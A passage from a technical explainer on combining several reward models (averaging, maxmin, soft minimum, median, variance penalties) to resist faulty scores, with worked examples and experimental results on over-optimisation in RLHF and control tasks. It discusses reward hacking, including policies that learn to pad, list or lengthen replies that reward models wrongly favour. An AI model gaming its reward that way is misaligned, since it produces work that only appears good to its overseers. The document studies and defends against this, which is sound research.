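| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.95 | Even | 103 | Push |
| Maxmin | Even | never | Push |
| Soft minimum, β = 2 | Even | never | Push |
| Soft minimum, β = 20 | Mixed | 33 | Push |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | Mixed | never | Mixed |
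| Mean of the two lowest scores | Even | never | Mixed |
| Median | Mixed | never | Mixed |
| Elimination in the order A, B, C | Push | 15 | Push |
| Elimination in the order B, C, A | Mixed | never | Mixed |
| Elimination in the order C, B, A | Mixed | never | Push |
| A capped at 8, B capped at 7, then C | Even | never | Even or Mixed (tie) |

The elimination rows use a threshold of 3 for every model. The median rule picks the reply with the highest middle score.

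### A falsely high score

Under the averaging rule, each point A adds to Push's score raises its mean by a third of a point, so Push overtakes Mixed when M passes 21. Adding sound models raises that threshold, so if the set contained A and twelve copies each of B and C, M would have to pass 128. But a large enough error in A still puts Push first, however many sound models there are.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about human labellers. They study systems that learn a separate reward function from each labeller and try to maximise the labellers' average welfare. One labeller who misreports their preferences can make an existing method of this kind perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature of the outcome that matters to nobody, which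 pulls the policy away from what the others want. A reward model that overstates a feature's importance because of a fault can have the same effect.

Minimax regret is slightly more vulnerable to a faulty model than averaging is. A higher M increases the regret of every other reply, and once M passes 19, Mixed's regret under A exceeds Push's largest regret of 7.

Alpha-maxmin resists longer as α rises. When Even is Push's closest rival, Push wins once M exceeds

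(8 − 3α) / (1 − α)

which is 103 at α = 0.95 and 503 at α = 0.99. Copies of B and C wouldn't change these limits, because the rule uses only the highest and lowest scores.

Under maxmin, M has no effect once it is above 1, because C's score for Push is 1. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that averaging doesn't stop a policy from exploiting one model that overestimates the reward, but that taking the minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the reward. The second claim is a little too strong. If some model doesn't overestimate a reply, the reply's true reward is at least its lowest score, but the true reward can still fall as the lowest score rises. For example, if B is correct, switching from Mixed to Even raises the lowest score from 3 to 6 but lowers the true reward from 9 to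 7.

The soft minimum also limits what a high score can do. Let m be an option's lowest score across n equally probable models. The sum inside the logarithm contains the term exp(−m/β), and all the other terms are positive, so

V(a) ≤ −β · log( exp(−m/β) / n ) = m + β · log n

With n models, an option's soft minimum is at least its lowest score and at most β · log n above it. With three models and β = 2, Push's soft minimum therefore can't exceed 1 + 2.2 = 3.2, while Even's is 6.8. The same bounds guarantee that no other option's lowest score can exceed the chosen option's by more than β · log n. Alpha-maxmin has a guarantee like this only if the scores are bounded.

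When only one model is faulty, there is a tighter limit. As A's score rises without bound, its term in the sum vanishes, and the option's value approaches the soft minimum of the other models' scores plus

β · log( n / (n − 1) )

At β = 2, this extra amount is 0.81 points with three models and 0.08 with 25, so adding sound models reduces a faulty model's influence. A large β weakens the protection. In the running example, no value of M makes Push win if β is below about 14.9, but at β = 20 Push wins once M passes 33.

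Under the variance penalty, a high score can count against an option. At λ = 0.01, Push wins only when M is between about 24 and 129. Once λ exceeds about 0.02, Push never wins, but a false high score can then make a good reply lose. For example, at λ = 0.05, if A scores Mixed at 40 instead of 12, Mixed's value drops from 7.30 to 4.19 and Even wins.

For lexicographic rules, the faulty model's rank matters more than the size of its error. If A comes first with a threshold of 3, Push wins once M is more than 3 above Mixed's score of 12. If B or C comes first, it eliminates Push before the agent consults A, but A can still affect the choice among the remaining replies. In the order B, C, A, a false score of 16 for Even would make Even win instead of Mixed, a loss of 2 points under B. B's threshold limits this loss to 3 points. With a cap of 8, A can safely come first.

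### A falsely low score

When C scores Even and Mixed at −5, maxmin picks Push, whose lowest score is 1. Exaggerated scores from A could not change maxmin's choice, but these low scores from C make it pick the reply that exploits A. If Push isn't on the list, maxmin picks Idle, while averaging still picks Mixed, with a mean of 5.33. Averaging would pick Idle only if C scored Mixed below −21.

Under maxmin, any one model can rule out an action by scoring it low enough. The same is true of the soft minimum, because of the ceiling that makes it resist exaggeration. An action's value can't exceed m + β · log n, where m is its lowest score and n is the number of models. This ceiling drops by a point whenever the lowest score does, however high the other scores are. At β = 2, Even and Mixed are each worth about −2.8, and the rule chooses Push.

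Adding models to the set makes vetoes more common. If each of 25 models wrongly gives a very low score to 2 per cent of good replies, independently of the others, only 60 per cent of good replies avoid a veto. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the caution of taking the minimum can reduce performance.

At λ = 0.05, the variance penalty still picks Mixed, but only because it penalises Push heavily for A's score of 30. At λ = 0.5, every reply except Idle has a negative value, so the agent refuses. The mean of the two lowest scores also picks Mixed, by 2 to Push's 1.5. If C's false score were below −6, this rule would pick Push.

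With elimination, C's error again matters most if C comes first. If the order is C, B, A, the rule removes Even and Mixed in the first step. If the order is B, C, A, model C gives the two remaining replies the same low score, so its error has no effect.

### The median

The median picks Mixed in all three situations. With three models, a single faulty model can't move the median outside the range of the other two scores, so A can move Push's median only between 1 and 2, however large M becomes. More generally, with 2k + 1 models, k faulty ones can't move the median outside the range of the sound models' scores.

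Voting theorists value the same property. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) propose a system in which voters grade the candidates and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. A voter who has already graded a candidate above the median can't help that candidate by raising the grade further.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median to limit the damage from labellers who misreport. They first show that, with k labellers, a method that never rewards lying can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, even with unlimited data. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one labeller or always choose between the same two options. Both can turn out badly for almost everyone. They also find that MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off labeller,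 gives labellers a reason to lie.

They therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an outcome, with a margin of error. It takes the median weight for each feature, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result within those margins. The incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons, if the comparisons cover the possible policies well and a policy can vary each feature independently. These guarantees don't automatically apply to the median rule in the table, which takes the median of the scores for each reply rather than of the weights. The 1/k limit also doesn't apply directly to faulty models, because their errors aren't strategic.

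One faulty model can still move the median when the sound models disagree. B scores Mixed at 9 and C scores it at 3, so A's score can put Mixed's median anywhere from 3 to 9. If A falsely scored Mixed at 2 instead of 12, the median would drop to 3 and the rule would choose Even.

A more serious weakness is that the median doesn't reflect how bad the lowest score is. A reply that scores 10, 10 and −1,000 has a median of 10, the same as one that scores 10, 10 and 10. If only the third model can detect dangerous medical advice, the rule discards the warning the agent needs. Eisenstein and colleagues say that a method for combining reward models should intuitively be conservative and give a lower score when the models disagree. They include the median among their methods, but it doesn't always do this.

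### Ordinary noise

Most errors are much smaller than these. Suppose five models score each reply, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The standard deviation of the error is then s/√5, or 0.45s, for the mean score, 0.54s for the median and 0.67s for the minimum. The minimum is also about 1.16s too low on average, but this lowers every reply's score equally and doesn't affect which reply is chosen.

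The extra noise does affect it. If one reply is truly better than another by s, these are the chances of choosing the better one:

| Scores used | Chance of choosing the better reply |
|---|---|
| One model | 76% |
| Minimum of five | 86% |
| Median of five | 91% |
| Mean of five | 94% |

The minimum discards most of the information in the scores. It is still better than relying on one model, but averaging cancels errors better. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time and found that the minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

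### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent has an estimate Vᵢ of each option's true value μᵢ, and each estimate is correct on average. If the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high, because a high estimate is more likely to contain a favourable error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. Then

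V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last quantity averages zero, so the first averages at least zero.

When all the options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations and the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At Δ = 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* their paper, which originally gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

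Averaging several models reduces the noise, so the agent overrates its choice by less. With ten equally good replies, an agent using one model overrates its choice by 1.54s on average, while an agent using the mean of five overrates it by 0.69s. An error that affects all the replies equally, such as 5 extra points for each, doesn't contribute because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of the outcome. The choice itself isn't necessarily bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent has no other reason to favour one option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

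Picking the option with the highest estimate can backfire when some estimates are noisier than others. In an example from a comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, someone must choose one of ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, but each contains 45 coins. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 5 fewer coins than choosing the accurately labelled one.

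Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule, before choosing. If true values have mean μ₀ and variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance σ², the corrected estimate under bell-shaped distributions is

( τ² · V + σ² · μ₀ ) / ( τ² + σ² )

Suppose replies have an average true reward of 5, with a variance of 9. Adjusting each score toward that average according to its error variance turns a score of 11 with an error variance of 1 into 10.4, and a score of 12 with an error variance of 36 into 6.4. The agent therefore chooses the reply with the lower original score. Like correcting the probabilities in the averaging rule, this adjustment requires the agent to know how reliable each score is.

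### Rare large overestimates

Averaging the models' scores works slightly better than taking their minimum when errors are ordinary, but occasional huge overestimates reverse that ranking. Suppose five models score 1,000 drafts whose true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the models' ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1. With only these errors, choosing the draft with the highest mean score gives one about 6.3 points better than a typical draft, and choosing by the highest minimum score gives a result less than 0.2 points worse than that.

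Suppose each model also has an independent 1 per cent chance of overrating any draft by 50 points. One such error adds 10 points to a draft's mean, while the best of 1,000 drafts is about 6.5 points better than a typical one. About 49 drafts are overrated by at least one model, so an overrated draft almost always has the highest mean. The winner is on average only about 2 points better than a typical draft, and it is often one that two models overrate.

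The minimum fails in this way only if all five models overrate the same draft, which has a chance of about one in ten million in a search of 1,000 drafts. The median fails if at least three models do so, which has a chance of about 1 per cent with 1,000 drafts and 63 per cent with 100,000. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. No rule that uses only the scores can correct an error shared by every model.

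Rare large underestimates are much less harmful in a wide search. If each model instead underrates 1 per cent of drafts by 50 points, the minimum rule rejects about 49 of the 1,000. The best remaining draft is nearly as good, and the loss averages about 0.03 points. The veto causes large losses when there are few options, or when a model gives low scores to a whole class of good replies and further searching only finds more replies of that class.

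*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies training on a reward model whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The usual penalty on divergence from the reference policy may not prevent over-optimisation then. For example, suppose the reference policy produces a worthless reply once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores that reply at one million. A policy that produces it once in 100,000 attempts gains about 10 points of mean score, even though its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00008 and its true reward has barely improved.

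Whether training finds such a policy depends on how it proceeds, and the true reward may improve as well. But according to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, failure is likely in many settings, including some where developers cap the divergence itself. Its remedy is a reward function that is bounded or has lighter tails. If the score were capped at 30, the same worthless reply would add only 0.0003 points. Taking the minimum score from several independent models makes extreme errors much rarer but doesn't bound them, so a fixed cap is useful even under maxmin.

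### Which errors favour which rule

Averaging is best when errors are modest, independent and about equally large for every option. Hahami and colleagues also consider averaging essentially optimal when a strong penalty keeps a language model close to the reference policy.

Maxmin or a soft minimum with a small β is better when the agent searches widely and its models occasionally score bad replies very highly. The agent then loses little from ordinary noise and avoids a much larger loss from rare overestimates. Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum appropriate when a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction.

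The median is safer if a model may wrongly reject whole classes of good replies, provided that most models are sound and none is the only one that can detect a serious harm. A developer who knows which model is unreliable can instead rank it low or cap its scores, and keep the information from the others.

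## What experiments show

Researchers have tested some of these rules on language models and in simulated control problems. Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) each compared several ways of combining a handful of trained reward models. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Liu, Sun and Zheng applied maxmin to an infinite set of reward models built around a single proxy. None of the three studies tested alpha-maxmin, lexicographic semiorders, minimax regret or the soft minimum.

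### A large model in place of people

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two replies to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. Because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, they also made a noisy version of the data in which 25 per cent of the labels were wrong.

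They then trained five proxies on the same labels. In most experiments, each proxy had 44 million parameters. The proxies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers compared four ways to score a reply: a single proxy's score, the mean of all five, the minimum, and the mean with a variance penalty.

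They optimised these scores in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between this procedure and the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 for 16 replies and 8.4 for 12,500, the largest number in the study. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7, so strong optimisation by this method is expensive. Writing and scoring 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on an A100, a processor for AI work.

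*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) changes the language model's weights. The model writes some replies, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely, and the process repeats, here for 3,000 steps. Small adjustments can add up to a large change, so developers usually add a penalty of β times the divergence from the starting model.

In best-of-n sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, even with 12,500 replies and noisy labels. Averaging led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single proxy, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Those figures cover all three ways of combining the proxies, including the mean, so part of the gain came from using five proxies rather than from combining them cautiously.

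Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small departure penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. Preventing it with a single proxy required β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, averaging gave its best final result at β = 0.1, ten times the value that suited the two cautious rules.

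The researchers also measured how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent when it trained with a variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently led the model towards replies that some proxies overrated. Alpha-maxmin might well strengthen that tendency because it gives extra weight to the highest score, but this is only a prediction.

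The variance penalty worked well over a wide range of λ, and λ = 0.5 did best in best-of-n sampling. In the running example, the same value ranks Idle above Push. The experiments probably showed no such harm partly because five proxies with the same data and pretraining rarely disagree as much as A, B and C do.

These results come from small models, and the gold model that judged the replies also supplied the labels. A neural network's preferences may be easier for other neural networks to learn than human preferences are.

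### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and between replies in helpful dialogue. In a third task, reward models trained on labels for single examples judged whether a news summary was consistent with its source.

Their main innovation was to vary the pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a large body of general text. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds, which determined both the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing the 25 reward models per task and size mentioned earlier. From these they assembled ensembles of five reward models that either all came from the same pretrained model or each came from a different one.

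Shared pretraining hid errors in reward models' scores. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above an average summary. Reward models with the same pretraining measured a gain of 2.0 points, and those with different pretraining measured 1.7. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the scoring model had different pretraining, compared with about a tenth when it had the same pretraining.

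The table shows how often the chosen reply beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. The pool contained 64 replies for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Scores used | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Dialogue, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean, same pretraining | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean, different pretraining | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
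| Mean minus standard deviation, different pretraining | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median, different pretraining | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum, different pretraining | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

With the largest models, taking the minimum did worse than the other three rules applied to the same kind of ensemble, as expected if most errors were ordinary noise. With the smallest and least accurate models, it did slightly better than taking the mean. On dialogue, the mean of five models with the same pretraining beat the minimum of five with different pretraining, so a poor choice of rule can cancel the benefit of a more varied ensemble.

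Varied pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the language model can move much further from its starting point. These are average scores for helpful dialogue, again from the larger reward model, after training with the smallest reward models:

| Penalty β | One model | Mean, same pretraining | Mean, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
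| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

A weaker penalty allows stronger optimisation, and the scores in all three columns eventually fall. The ensemble with different pretraining holds up best, but it is also over-optimised. Subtracting the standard deviation didn't help it here. At β = 0.025, that rule scored 0.64, about half the plain mean's score.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also ran the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on those data. Ensembles again did better than single models, but this evaluation showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the first had.

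The results of the two 2023 studies seem to conflict on the minimum, possibly because the studies searched through different numbers of replies. Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 replies, and their detailed reinforcement learning results cover the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but not the minimum. Coste and colleagues searched through as many as 12,500 replies, using proxies trained on noisy labels. Rare large overestimates matter more when there are more replies to choose from, and the minimum is good at excluding them. But the studies also used different models, data and judges, so it's unclear whether this is the reason.

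### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the language models had picked up in training. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the replies people preferred and those they rejected. After training on the ensemble's score, about half of the language model's replies were lists. In the Reddit task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post, although people had shown only a slight preference for length or copying. The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which makes a summary less likely to contradict its source but also less informative.

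The ensembles didn't prevent these changes because all their members rewarded them. A different rule wouldn't have helped. If the running example had a fifth reply, Padded, with a true reward of 2 and 10 extra points from all three models for its length, it would score 12 under each. The averaging rule, maxmin, the median, the soft minimum and the variance penalty would all pick Padded. The variance penalty wouldn't reduce its value at all, since its three scores are identical.

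More generally, suppose each model's score for option a is the true score S\*(a), plus an error b(a) common to all the models, plus an error eᵢ(a) of its own:

Sᵢ(a) = S\*(a) + b(a) + eᵢ(a)

Under any of those five rules, and under alpha-maxmin, the option's value is then b(a) plus the value it would have had without the shared error. Caution can reduce the influence of eᵢ(a) but not that of b(a).

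This limit applies to any rule that uses only the table of scores. If Padded is worth 12 in one world and 2 in another, but the table is the same in both, the rule must make the same choice in both worlds, so it can't be right in both. The agent needs other information to tell the worlds apart, such as a human judgement, a model without the shared error, or the fact that the reference policy almost never produces replies like Padded.

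Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for replies near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the language model towards replies on which every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. They recommend methods that explicitly measure how far a reply is from the preference data.

### Building a better set

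A decision rule can only use disagreements among the reward models it is given, so the choice of models matters at least as much as the choice of rule. Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping much. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three models to four, but usually little from four to five.

Different pretraining gives more useful variety than different fine-tuning, but pretraining several large models from scratch is expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models for others to experiment with. They also describe two cheaper approaches that other researchers have tried, both of which start from a single pretrained model. One fine-tunes only a small number of added weights for each member of the ensemble. The other averages the weights of several reward models to produce one, which leaves a single score per reply and so gives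 the agent no information about disagreement between the models.

Pretraining the ensemble members differently doesn't help with errors that come from their shared preference data. A developer could train some members on separately collected data, or include a model that checks for one known problem, such as padding. This requires some idea of which errors to expect.

The alternative is to define the set of reward models by a condition instead of training each one. An agent can then guard against reward models that nobody has thought of, provided they meet the condition.

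### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Liu and colleagues build on work by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, who assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

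Their remedy uses a policy's *occupancy measure*, μ_π(s, a), the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. For a language model that writes a single reply to each prompt, how often it gives each reply determines this measure. A policy's average reward depends only on these shares, so comparing them with the reference policy's shows where the policy has changed its behaviour.

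Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises

E_π[R] − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²

where R is the proxy, E_π is the average under the new policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the change in occupancy:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

The penalty is zero if the two policies behave identically. It is larger when r is low, because the proxy is then less reliable and the agent has more reason to stay close to familiar behavior.

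Chi-squared divergence is especially sensitive to rare actions becoming more common. In the earlier example, where a worthless reply goes from once in a billion to once in 100,000, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.00008 and the chi-squared divergence is about 0.1.

### Maxmin over every correlated reward

ORPO still optimises a single proxy. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the lowest average reward over every reward function that has the assumed correlation with it. Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Their set contains every R with the same mean and variance and with

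E_ref[ R · P ] = r

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. Since all the members have the same mean and variance, they share a scale by construction. The objective is

max over π of { min over R of E_π[R] }

Although the set is infinite, the inner minimum has an exact formula. Every R in the set can be written as

R = r · P + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P, but is otherwise free. The first part earns the new policy r · E_π[P], whatever Z is. The adversary chooses Z to be lowest where the policy has increased its visits for reasons the proxy doesn't account for.

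To find how much damage this can do, let W be the relative change in visits, μ_π/μ_ref − 1. Its variance under the reference policy is χ². The part of W that is proportional to P has variance E_π[P]², which leaves χ² − E_π[P]² for the rest. The adversary does most damage by making Z perfectly negatively correlated with that remainder. The lowest average reward is therefore

r · E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − E_π[P]² )

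Liu and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Like ORPO, it rewards a high proxy score and penalises departures from the reference policy. But it doesn't penalise a change in behaviour exactly proportional to the proxy, because the correlation already determines how such a change affects the true reward.

If the true reward is in the set and the new policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, the true reward improves by at least the amount the formula gives. The agent averages over replies before taking the minimum, which is less cautious than taking the minimum for each reply, as the two 2023 studies did.

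In the running example, suppose A is the proxy, the reference policy sends each of the four replies equally often, and r is 0.4. The best policy sends Push 60 per cent of the time, Mixed 24 per cent and Even 16 per cent. This raises the expected reward by 0.35 standard deviations under every reward function in the set.

But B's correlation with A across the four replies is about −0.01, and C's is about −0.11, so the set built around A excludes both. These are the two models under which Push lowers the true reward, from 4.50 to 4.48 if B is correct and from 2.50 to 2.28 if C is correct.

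### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments that earlier researchers had used to study flawed rewards:

- *Traffic*: self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewards speed in place of short commuting times.
- *Pandemic*: the agent chooses lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
- *Glucose*: the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy measures the cost of treatment, and the true reward measures the risk to health.
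- *Tomato*: the agent waters plants on a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at the sprinkler.
- *Language model*: a model with 1.4 billion parameters answers prompts. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

During training, the agents received only the proxy reward. The table gives average rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The worst case is the lowest average over the set, excluding anything the reference policy was found never to do.

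| Environment | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maxmin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.54 | −1.71 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maxmin has a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, but a lower true reward in Traffic, Tomato and the language-model task. In Pandemic, ORPO gets a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and maxmin avoids this. The comparison of true rewards somewhat favours ORPO because its value of r was chosen to give the highest true reward, which a developer who can't see the true reward couldn't do.

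In the worst case, all the maxmin agents still do worse than the reference policy. Every reward function in the set averages 0 under that policy, so its worst case is exactly 0. An agent that had found the maxmin policy would never score below 0, because it could always copy the reference policy. Training therefore made the agents much less exposed than ORPO to a bad reward function, but it didn't find the optimum. The agents' worst-case scores also don't guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

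A smaller set of reward functions gave better guarantees. In a second version of the method, every reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. Against this set, the agents had worst cases of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, both above the reference policy. But these guarantees depended on the list of features. When the researchers replaced the proxy's features with those of the true reward, some of which the agents hadn't seen in training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

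Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five reward models for the language model. They report that it improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case reward than their own method. This is a weak test of ensembles because the five models shared their pretraining and the agent maximised their mean. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that ensembles usually do better when their members have different pretraining. A developer could also combine the two approaches by using an ensemble to make a better proxy and then building the correlated set around it.

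### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation condition covers only actions that the reference policy takes. If the reference policy never takes some action, a reward function in the set can give that action any score, however low. In theory, the maxmin agent therefore avoids the action completely, because taking it would make the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, and with it the penalty, infinite.

In practice, the agent has to estimate that ratio. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, it uses a neural network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO program barely trained this network. In Traffic, its error stayed at about 1.4, the same as if it gave even odds every time. With much longer training, the error fell below 0.2.

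Better estimates also improved ORPO. With the longer training, the share of time it spent on things the reference policy never did fell to about half its earlier level in Traffic and about an eighth in Tomato. Its worst case improved in all four environments where the researchers tried this. The longer training also took more computing time, up from about 7 hours to 37 in Glucose.

Tomato is simple enough for the researchers to count unfamiliar actions directly. The retrained version of ORPO had a better worst case than maxmin on familiar actions (−1.09 against −1.37), but it took unfamiliar actions 0.0031 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0010 per cent for maxmin. Maxmin would have the better worst case overall only if an unfamiliar action could score below about −13,500 standard deviations.

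In Pandemic and Glucose, the network detected no unfamiliar actions under any policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to detect them.

### Choosing the correlation

The correlation r determines how cautious the agent is, but nobody can calculate it without the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents with values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value whose agent had the best worst-case result. They say there is currently no principled way to choose r, and suggest starting with a moderate value of around 0.3 or 0.4.

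Their results make it hard to interpret the best value of r. In Traffic, they tested agents against the set of reward functions with a correlation of 0.9. The agent trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of about −9,330, while the agent trained with r = 0.3 had one of −22. The first agent was trained for exactly that test, so it would have done at least as well as the second if training had found the best policy. A moderate r may therefore have worked well because it made training more successful, rather than because it was close to the real correlation.

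A developer could estimate r by asking people to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and comparing their scores with the proxy's. But such a sample would contain few, if any, of the rare actions that a strong optimiser is likely to find.
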